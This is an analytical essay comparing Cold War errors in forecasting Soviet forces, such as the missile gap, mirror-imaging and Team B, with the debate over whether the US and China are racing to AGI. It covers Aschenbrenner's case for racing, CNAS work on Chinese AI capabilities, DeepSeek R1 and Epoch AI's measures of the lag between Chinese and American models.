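American nuclear planners in the 1960s relied on assured destruction, the ability to absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. A country with that aim has little reason to keep adding missiles once enough of them would survive an attack. American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders had the same aim, so they expected them to settle for rough parity at most. In a 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of ICBMs. By 1967 or 1968 they conceded that it might want parity, but they did not seriously consider that it might want superiority until 1974 and 1975.

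In February 1977, officials on the staff that oversaw the intelligence agencies reviewed the estimates made since 1960. Their draft, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), concluded that Soviet leaders had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s for a more traditional doctrine. The Soviet missile force had developed as an extension of the artillery. The reviewers thought that analysts who had considered this would have been more ready to expect the Soviets to want preponderance. The evidence was in military writings and similar sources that the agencies already had but had not studied enough.

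Mirror-imaging was only one reason for the low forecasts. The same officials found that analysts had also relied on ordinary evidence that turned out to be misleading, such as how long the existing missile programmes had been running and how obsolete the missiles were.

Mirror-imaging is a different mistake from inflated counting. Believers in the bomber gap were wrong about how many bombers the Soviet Union had, and photographs of factories and airfields eventually corrected them. The analysts who predicted parity were wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted, and they could have made that mistake even with a perfect missile count. The two errors can also bias estimates in opposite directions. The forecasts of the 1950s overstated Soviet strength, while mirror-imaging in the 1960s understated Soviet ambition.

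### Team B

The best-known use of the charge came from people who thought the intelligence agencies were too relaxed about the Soviet threat. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, wanted a rival assessment. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused because he found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could be more thorough than the agencies. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976.

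Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team that examined Soviet objectives, which became known as Team B. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired Army intelligence general, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz sat on its advisory panel. The team had twelve weeks to study the data behind the official estimate. It was told to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought. It did not try to judge whether the Soviets could achieve those aims, and it almost entirely ignored American forces.

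The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) admits that the organisers deliberately chose people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held, and that the work suffered because the time was too short.

Team B's critique of the agencies was better than this method would suggest. Satellites and listening posts produced "hard" data about weapons. Information about Soviet purposes was mostly "soft". It came from doctrine, speeches and the reports of a few spies, and it was scarce or open to several readings. The agencies therefore wrote a great deal about what the Soviets were building and very little about why. Team B argued that this did not keep opinions about Soviet aims out of the estimates. Nobody can interpret a missile count without some idea of what the missiles are for. An analyst who doesn't state that idea will use one unconsciously, and the easiest one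 to assume is what their own country would want.

Team B traced the agencies' assumptions to American life. In its view, Americans were a commercial people who thought that peace was normal and that both parties to a deal should profit. They saw nuclear danger as something quite new because no enemy could strike their country until the Soviets deployed ICBMs. The team argued that these habits of thought led the agencies to believe that Moscow was building its forces for defence, that it was mainly reacting to American programmes, and that it would spend more on its civilians once it had parity.

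Pipes and his colleagues then gave their own account of Soviet aims. They wrote that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as one instrument of coercion among many, sought superiority in every branch of the armed forces, and seemed to have concluded that a nuclear war "could be fought and won". In the team's view, the Soviets' ultimate goal was still global hegemony, and the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. According to The Harvard Crimson (1977), Pipes said at a Harvard dinner in October 1977 that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982.

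Some of the supporting analysis was poor. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find American missile submarines, including some that did not rely on sound, but the agencies had seen no working non-acoustic system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" given the spending, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. By this reasoning, failure to find a weapon is evidence that the enemy has hidden it. Air Force officers had reasoned similarly when they claimed that ICBMs no one could find were hidden in monasteries. Team B was more convincing when it said that American experts understood the technology too poorly to rule out a Soviet success.

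Team B also relied on American practice when it suited the argument. The agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, could fly far enough to attack the United States. Team B pointed out that Strategic Air Command planned to use the FB-111 against Soviet targets by refuelling it in the air, and that the Backfire could refuel too. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tankers, had practised refuelling very little, and based the aircraft in places that suited targets in Europe and China, but it still thought they could well have designed the Backfire for both roles. The FB-111 comparison helped show what the Backfire could do, but it was weak evidence of how Soviet commanders planned to use it. Analysts had once before forecast 500 bombers from factory space, and Team B now forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, with more possible because photographs showed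 the plant expanding.

### How Team B's judgements held up

The officials who reviewed the report in 1977 upheld the charge of mirror-imaging, but wrote that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented". They also found that Team B had sometimes seen mirror-imaging where there was none. On anti-submarine warfare, for example, the agencies had discussed how the Soviet approach differed from the American one and had reached their more relaxed conclusion by analysis. The reviewers also rejected the suggestion that the agencies had played down the Soviet build-up to please policymakers. Because the reviewers worked for the intelligence community and had some reason to defend it, their agreement with the main criticism is more convincing.

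The Senate Intelligence Committee came to a similar view in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. It thought outside review was legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions. But it criticised the organisers for recruiting from only one segment of opinion, and the team for spending much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to be writing alternatives to the new one.

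Later historians have been harsher on Team B. After the government declassified most of the records, Raymond Garthoff judged that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong, according to the encyclopaedia article *Team B*. His judgment seems right about many of Team B's specific corrections but too sweeping about its complaint of mirror-imaging, which the agencies' own reviewers had confirmed.

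Pipes thought events had proved the team right. He told the broadcaster WGBH that the Carter administration first rejected the findings, then appointed its own panel, which reached very similar conclusions within a couple of years. President Carter then issued a new directive on nuclear war, PD-59. The second panel's agreement is some evidence for the team's view, but American officials were soon talking about winning a war too. Pipes's 1986 defence, *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, recalls one who argued that failing to prepare to win a war would be grounds for impeaching him. That official could prepare to win a war without wanting one or expecting to come out of it well, and so could a Soviet general.

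The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* says the Soviets strove to be able to survive a nuclear war and defeat the main enemy if deterrence failed, and that they meant this effort to help prevent such a war. If so, Team B was right to correct the agencies' belief that Soviet leaders shared the American idea of deterrence. But the correction did not show that Moscow was more likely to attack.

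Soviet statements could not settle the matter. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* records that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, several times called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness". A Hoover Institution commentary argues that from the late 1960s Moscow worked hard to convince Americans that it shared their way of thinking. But Soviet officers set out their views in a large professional literature, most of it classified, and few American researchers had the language skills or patience to read the unclassified part.

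Hawks still make the charge of mirror-imaging. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of Team B's report, warns that some of the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments of adversaries.

### The charge in the debate about AI

Team B said that Americans had projected their own moderation onto Moscow. Critics of the AGI race make the same accusation about Beijing, but they draw the opposite conclusion because they say Americans have projected their own ambition.

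Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote the May 2026 Transformer article on how Silicon Valley promoted the race, writes that American policymakers and technology leaders have turned China into a "two-dimensional mirror" for their own fears and dreams of AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, it became popular in Washington to think that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. In Liu's account, officials then combined these ideas with an existing rivalry and concluded that the two countries were racing to AGI.

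The China specialists Liu interviewed describe a different outlook in Beijing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the Communist Party sees AI "in a very instrumental way" and is asking what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Graham Webster of Stanford says Americans tell a heroic story about achieving AGI, in which one laboratory or system reaches the frontier and humanity enters a new era. He does not see that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind.

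Sheehan and Webster study China for a living, so their testimony carries more weight than anything the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission offered in 2024, though it is still only about how people talk. Liu's article also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Attributing that aim to them is therefore not mirror-imaging, although their companies have invested far less than American ones. Some Chinese scientists accept the goal but doubt the American method. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, argues that true AGI will need a body that can act on the physical world.

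Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the fullest version of the argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes it at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strong form of the AI race story comes almost entirely from the West and does not match how people in China describe AI competition. He concludes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but mainly between US-based companies.

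In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent. These advisers regarded current AI as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not a sufficient one. In their account, China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether those leaders even saw it as desirable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke qualified their conclusion, writing that China "does not appear" to be racing and is not doing so "presently".

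The word "fiction" can imply an honest mistake, such as mirror-imaging, or deliberate deception. Ó hÉigeartaigh also says that many prominent promoters of the race stand to benefit from it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some promoters probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Liu cites a report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If so, it was not mirror-imaging, even though it used an American model to describe China. Sincere and dishonest speakers may make the same claim, so the charge of mirror-imaging needs evidence about what the speaker believes as well as about China.

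### What exactly Americans are said to project

The belief at issue is that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is more specific than wanting to be good at AI. The critics say that this belief is American and that there is no good evidence that China's leaders share it. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, likewise finds it particularly among American policymakers and think tanks.

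Even if all this is true, China may still want the best AI in the world and be competing hard for it. AI might even reach a point where the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely, which Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts as plausible. He worries that governments with very different ideas of the stakes will struggle to deter one another or keep agreements, and asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if decision-makers had disagreed wildly about how destructive nuclear weapons were. Team B believed that the superpowers did disagree about what nuclear weapons were for, and was also alarmed by the disagreement.

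Not all Americans who talk about a race have this finish line in mind. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the Trump administration's 2025 action plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Americans who worry about losing that contest are worried about customers and standards, and many of the critics agree that China competes for those.

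### What the charge can prove

Suppose an analyst's only reason for thinking that Beijing wants to reach AGI first is that Washington does. That reason is not evidence of Beijing's aims, because the analyst would have it even if Beijing had no such wish. Anyone who notices this should go back to what they would have believed without the analyst's argument. They should not conclude that Beijing does not want to reach AGI first, because the analyst's mistake is not evidence of that either.

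Team B showed that the intelligence agencies had assumed Soviet leaders were like Americans, then too quickly offered a much more threatening picture that needed separate proof. A critic of the AGI race makes the same mistake by showing that Americans project their own aims onto China and concluding that China is content to put AI into factories. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do better because they cite Chinese plans and policies as well as American habits, although whether those documents support their conclusion is a separate question.

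A projection can also be correct, because rivals sometimes do want the same thing, particularly when the same technology offers them the same rewards. Someone who believes the race is real can argue that any government would want to reach AGI first if doing so brought lasting power. That argument relies on incentives rather than on any resemblance between the Chinese and Americans, and it fails only if the reward is not real or if China's leaders do not see it.

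Chinese officials' writing for one another is better evidence of their views than their statements to foreigners. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in English that talk of an AI race was pushing the two countries into a cycle of mistrust. He may well have been sincere, but Brezhnev also gave public assurances, and they could not show what his generals believed. Rendall and colleagues sensibly qualify their claim that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence with the words "at any rate in public".

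Actions are harder to fake, but people can misread them if they expect a rival to act as America would. Liu calls centralising computing power a necessary condition for any serious state-led effort to build AGI as Silicon Valley defines it, and notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. But the Manhattan Project was an American way of organising research. A Chinese government that wanted AGI might instead subsidise several competing companies or back a different technical route, such as Zhu's, and someone looking only for a Chinese Manhattan Project could miss either. The lack of a concerted move to centralise computing power is good evidence that China has no such project, but weaker evidence that it doesn't want AGI.

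Critics may also project their own caution. Many fear that advanced AI could escape human control, and want the two governments to cooperate to prevent this. That gives them a reason to welcome Chinese statements about safety, and they may assume that officials who use the same words share their fears. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report a "strong appetite for cooperation on risks" in China, and cite new institutions and proposals as evidence. These show that Beijing wants a part in governing AI, but they don't show that it would give up an advantage to make AI safer. The American analysts of the early 1970s also expected a rival to prefer prosperity at home to a costly competition, and to slow down once it felt secure.

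The hardest distinction to draw is between restraint and weakness. Team B argued that Soviet caution came less from prudence than from a realistic view of the balance of power, and that Moscow would grow bolder as the balance improved. The same could be true of China, whose AI companies have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for them, and that putting AI to wide use suits China's strengths. A government with no interest in reaching AGI first would behave much like one that wanted to but did not yet have the chips and money to try.

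A larger supply of chips would help show whether Beijing's restraint comes from choice or a shortage. If Beijing had plenty of chips and still steered them mainly to factories, hospitals and offices, the critics' reading would look much stronger. If it gathered them for the largest possible training runs, its earlier restraint would look like the result of a shortage.

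## The case that the race is real and the comparison misleads

Some believers in the race accept that Beijing may not be trying to reach AGI first, but think this makes little difference. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, took this view in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which became the best-known early statement of the race claim. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he admits that he does not know what the Communist Party intends, but argues that China's leaders will want AGI once they see what it can do and will then be able to compete for it.

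### The argument for urgency

Aschenbrenner's main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. He expects it to follow soon after AGI, because automated researchers would speed up AI research. A country with superintelligence could set the equivalent of billions of scientists to work on weapons, and might make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

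He illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, by tracking its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. If AI research accelerates fast enough, he thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

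American companies were well ahead when he wrote, but he saw a way for China to catch up. Its factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought better algorithms might give the Americans an advantage equal to having a data centre ten or even a hundred times larger, but that Chinese spies could easily steal those algorithms.

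He also wants a lead for safety. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a dangerous point to make sure it could control its systems, which it would not dare to do with a lead of two months. He thinks an early treaty would fail because either country could win by secretly breaking it. He proposes that Washington wait until an American victory is certain, then offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

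Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

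The Pentagon's public position is narrower. In January 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced a strategy to "extend our lead in military AI deployment" (*War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy*). In May its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told senators that American troops would suffer in combat if the country did not keep a dominant technological advantage. His opening statement, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), does not mention AGI. He reported as progress that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000.

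That is a contest over who puts AI to use fastest, and FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes China's military effort in the same way. Critics still object to the department's language. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), Jackie Singh points out that the strategy memo uses the phrase "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture and includes no argument that such a race exists. The Pentagon's position therefore supports the claim that military competition is urgent, but it offers little support for the claim that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest.

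### Leading, and afraid of losing the lead

Unlike believers in the missile gap, most people who say there is an AGI race think the United States is ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country had a lead and only needed to keep it. Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, also put the United States ahead but called its position perilous. At the May 2026 hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said the contest was "actually a race", like the nuclear one, and that China was about 6 to 12 months behind.

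The critics' best answer is that the missile gap was mostly a forecast too. The figure of 500 ICBMs was a prediction, and it was wrong about how fast the Soviet Union would build them. The claim that America may soon lose its AI lead is also a forecast about a rival's speed, and it could be wrong in the same way. It needs evidence about China's rate of progress, and people who believe the race is real disagree even about the size of the current lead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* puts it at only two or three months.

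So this reply works against critics who take the race claim to mean that China is ahead, but not against critics who say that believers exaggerate how quickly China could overtake the US.

### A count and a threshold

The missile gap was a dispute about missiles, which could be counted, and satellite photographs eventually settled it. The AGI claim is a forecast about which country will first reach a certain level of ability. A complete inventory of China's models and chips would improve that forecast but could not settle the question, because a new or stolen method might change which country gets there first.

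Small leads may also matter much more in AI than they did in missiles. Once two countries can each destroy the other even after being attacked first, another hundred missiles change little, so McNamara could reassure Kennedy without an exact count. If Aschenbrenner is right, a country slightly ahead in AI at the critical moment would use its AI to improve its AI, and its lead would grow every month. People who accept this argument conclude that underestimating China is much worse than overestimating it, so the United States should prepare for a Chinese AGI effort even if one is unlikely.

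This is the believers' strongest reply, but the missile gap had a threshold too. The Gaither Committee was afraid that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Such a force would have given Moscow a decisive strategic advantage, and people made the same case for insurance against it. They were wrong about how many missiles the Soviets would build, and they tended to neglect what the United States would do in the meantime. By the end of 1960 it had a submarine on patrol with nuclear missiles, which the Soviets could not target with their ICBMs. A country that sees a rival approaching a threshold has time to respond, unless the approach is very fast.

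Much therefore depends on how quickly a lead in AI becomes power over other countries. The coalition in the Gulf War had spent many years building its weapons and training people to use them. A military that gets a better AI model still has to train people to use it. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a three-month lead "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting models to military use. Graylin's point about the Pentagon's slow certification of new models supports this.

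Aschenbrenner would answer that the first superintelligent systems might not need wide deployment. They could disable an enemy's forces by hacking, and research inside a data centre does not have to wait for military procurement. He acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow this down. The disagreement is about how much of the advantage comes from software and research, which could move quickly, and how much depends on factories, tests and soldiers. The Cold War offers little guidance on that, because missiles did not help design their successors, as AI systems might.

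The threshold also makes the race claim harder to test. A believer can respond to evidence that China is behind by saying it will catch up, and to evidence that it isn't trying by saying it will start. The Air Force protected its missile forecasts in much the same way. Aschenbrenner did better, because he made some predictions that could be proved wrong. He thought there was a very reasonable chance that China could make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale within a few years, and he expected the Chinese government to take notice as AI companies' revenues and data centres grew.

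### A follower can still be dangerous

In *Red Lines*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that Americans should judge Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how it ranks against their own. Relative rankings, Remler writes, make Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese system that could run a cyberattack by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system could do it better.

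Remler identifies seven leading Chinese developers, although the summary lists Baidu where the main text lists ByteDance. Most of the evidence concerns hacking. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, several Chinese models could manage common tasks but needed human help with multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did well enough to complete some tasks that a mid-level human operator might perform. Remler thought Chinese systems could reach that level during 2026.

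The Chinese models are more worrying than they look from their scores alone. Many are open-weight, so once someone has downloaded a model, no company can monitor its use or cut off access. The Chinese models also have weaker safeguards. DeepSeek-R1, for example, refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5.

The military evidence is thinner. Procurement records show that the Chinese armed forces are buying more systems based on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, and that some units have begun to use them for intelligence work. Remler thinks the models are good enough for selected analysis and planning tasks, but not yet for wider use. Weapons rarely have the power or hardware to run the models, and current AI performs poorly when signals are jammed or sensors are damaged.

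Critics of the race can accept nearly all of this. Khrushchev's medium-range missiles also made the Soviet Union dangerous in absolute terms in 1961, and even four ICBMs might have destroyed several American cities, but the claim of a missile gap was still false. The reply shows only that China can be a real threat even if the race is exaggerated.

Remler's evidence also gives the United States little reason to hurry towards AGI. An American breakthrough would not remove a Chinese model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Remler's six recommendations include assessing each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, warning the public about security flaws and sharing information with allies. A critic could support all of those and still oppose a new Manhattan Project. Remler's view that the best policies would reduce China's overall capacity to develop AI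 is more open to dispute, as this is the aim of the chip controls that Graylin wants to narrow.

Remler's most striking case of AI-assisted hacking is an almost fully automated campaign, probably by a Chinese group, that used a model from Anthropic, an American company. American systems are also dangerous by an absolute standard, and the stronger ones may be more so.

Not everyone at CNAS draws Aschenbrenner's conclusion about agreements either. In *Sharper* (2026), CNAS's guide to its own work, a summary of an article by Remler and Jacob Stokes presents talks with Xi about military AI as a chance to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on innovation. Such talks would aim for much less than the treaty Aschenbrenner called fanciful, so the two positions are compatible, but someone can take the Chinese threat seriously and still favor negotiating before an American victory.

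### Could Beijing change course quickly?

If China's leaders decided that AGI mattered, they could redirect the country's efforts faster than a democracy could. Michael made this point at a defence forum in California in 2025, saying that when the Chinese make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down", according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. Aschenbrenner's example of a quick turnaround is Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. On this view, evidence that Beijing is not racing today would no longer hold if its leaders changed their minds.

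Comparing a Chinese crash programme to Google makes China's position look better than it is, because Google already had the money, its own AI chips and many of the world's best researchers, and mainly had to concentrate them. A Chinese programme would first need far more computing power. Xi has made technological self-reliance a priority, yet Remler reports that American export controls have limited what Chinese companies can train and run. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both acknowledged the damage done by chip shortages. Even under a crash programme, factories for advanced chips would take years to build.

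People who think the AGI race is real can reply that the Soviet Union did eventually build a large missile force. It had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, and around 1970 it overtook the United States, which had stopped at 1,054. The first large increase took several years and the United States could watch it by satellite, so Washington had some warning but still forecast the result badly.

### Wohlstetter and the underestimates of the 1960s

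That failure is the basis of the main historical reply to the missile gap comparison. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, had helped create the alarm of the 1950s with his RAND studies of how vulnerable American bombers were. In 1974, in *Foreign Policy*, he attacked the belief that American officials habitually overestimated what the Soviets would build and ordered weapons to match, which led the Soviets to build more.

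Wohlstetter tested the first step by comparing American forecasts of Soviet forces with the numbers that American intelligence later counted for the same dates. The forecasts, usually given as a range, came from defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards and covered ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers. In 42 of 51 cases, even the high end of the range was too low. The middle of the range was too high only twice, and the low end was never too high. He also argued that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen since the late 1950s, which would be strange if the country had been in a spiralling race.

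This finding is a serious problem for anyone who treats the missile gap as typical, and it matches the CIA's own later judgement of the agencies' forecasts from the late 1960s. The argument still has followers, including the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which complains that the "action-reaction" account of the arms race goes largely unchallenged because so few people know the history.

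There are good objections to how much Wohlstetter's numbers can prove:

- He began in 1962, just after the missile gap collapsed. If he had started five years earlier, his sample would have included some of the worst overestimates of the Cold War.
- The 51 forecasts were not 51 separate tests. Officials kept repeating the same mirror-imaged assumption about Soviet aims, and one mistake could therefore spoil many forecasts.
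- The forecasts came from a defence secretary's case to Congress. For most of the period this was McNamara, who wanted to limit the American missile force and so had a reason to accept lower Soviet numbers.
- Counting missiles and bombers leaves out other weapons. In the same years, American officials worried about a nationwide Soviet missile defence that never appeared, and they developed missiles with several warheads partly to overcome it.

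The underestimates did not last either. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union caught up with the roughly 2,200 warheads on American ICBMs and was adding about 500 a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). At that rate it would have had about 7,000 by the mid-1980s, but some intelligence projections went as high as 14,000. American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and silo strength added to the alarm. The article attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the resulting sense of vulnerability.

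American forecasts of Soviet forces were therefore too high in the late 1950s, too low for much of the 1960s, and in some cases far too high again in the 1970s. Analysts seem to have overcorrected for their previous mistakes. Because the errors ran in both directions, the missile gap isn't evidence that Americans usually exaggerate their rivals, and Wohlstetter's finding isn't evidence that they are underestimating China.

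Wohlstetter also objected to the term "arms race" itself. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that it "misleads as much as it informs" about the superpowers. But Gray also thought the public had some reason to see a race, because each country had named the other as its main adversary and followed the other's weapons programmes almost desperately. Ó hÉigeartaigh's test requires at least two competitors trying to win. Gray's is much looser, and the United States and China could meet it even if they were pursuing different goals.

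### DeepSeek R1

The most recent example of underestimation involves AI directly. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in many steps before answering. On several mathematics and programming tests, it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had thought.

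Many outsiders had underestimated Chinese developers, including Aschenbrenner, who took China's potential more seriously than most. In June 2024 he called Chinese language models "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs" and said they were often mere copies of American open-source releases. He had also written that China did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years. In January 2025, a Chinese company published its own method for training a reasoning model, and researchers around the world began copying it.

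But R1 surprised investors and politicians more than it surprised specialists. DeepSeek had started a price war in China in May 2024, shown a preview of R1 in November and released V3, the model R1 was built on, in December. Some of the shock also came from a misunderstanding about cost, which led people who had underestimated DeepSeek in December to overestimate its efficiency by the end of January. The widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3 and left out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases.

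Amodei argued at the time that DeepSeek's V3 was the real innovation, that it came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the industry's steady gains in efficiency. He saw no reason to give up on chip controls. He wrote that the world might have two AI superpowers if China could get millions of chips, and that otherwise the United States and its allies might gain a commanding lead. Although DeepSeek had come close despite the controls, Amodei argued that the tens of thousands of good chips it had obtained, some of them before the rules tightened, would not be enough for the much larger systems to come.

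The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the comparison is better than it may first appear. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket and that people who had dismissed Soviet engineering were wrong. The missile gap came from the further inference that a country with one working rocket would soon have hundreds of missiles ready to fire. R1 similarly proved that a Chinese laboratory could do original work near the frontier, but it revealed little about the chips, money and political decisions that would determine whether China could do such work on the scale needed to reach AGI first.

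## How large the gap is: models, chips and data centres

In 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones ranged from a couple of weeks to about nine months. The estimates differ mostly because people measured different things at different times. The gap in chips and data centres is much wider and less disputed. Even Graylin, who thinks the models are almost level, writes that China is building only a fraction of what the United States is building.

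### How to calculate a lag in months

Measuring the lag between Chinese and American models requires a common scale. The research institute Epoch AI has built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day since early 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American score was no higher. Scores within one point count as equal.

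Three releases from 2025 show how this works:

| Release date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 144.0 |
| 16 April | o3 | OpenAI (US) | 146.8 |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba (China) | 145.3 |

Alibaba's Qwen model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 1.5 points below o3. No American model was clearly better than Qwen until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, a little over three months before 25 July. Counting instead from the March release of Gemini, the strongest American model that Qwen beat, gives a gap of four months, the smallest that Epoch reports.

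Chinese companies released several more models that year, but none scored noticeably higher than Qwen, so by 31 December the lag had grown to eight and a half months. A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, and then it falls suddenly. Two people using the same scores could both have been correct in reporting a lag of three months in July and more than eight in December.

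The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for the Qwen model is 141.9 to 148.4, which includes o3's score. If Qwen was really as good as o3, the lag in July was much shorter than three months.

A lag measures how long ago the leaders were at China's current level, which can differ from the time China would need to catch up. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch's index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Between January and May 2026 the open models were four months behind on average, or eight points. But Epoch AI has found that the best score in the world has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The most likely explanation is that American companies had recently made unusually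 large gains, which put them eight points ahead of a level they had held only four months earlier.

### Where the published estimates come from

Epoch's often-quoted figure of seven months is the average gap between the best American and Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025, not an estimate of the current gap. The average includes a 14-month gap in early 2024, before any Chinese model had beaten GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

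Graylin's figure of two to three months has the weakest support of the well-known estimates. He attributes it only to "recent market data", without naming a test or the models compared. Elsewhere he says that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones, which may be the basis for his figure.

Two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On problems from a university maths competition, the model scored 96 percent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both scores were close to the maximum, so the test could not show which model was better. But on a set of difficult hacking exercises, DeepSeek's model scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

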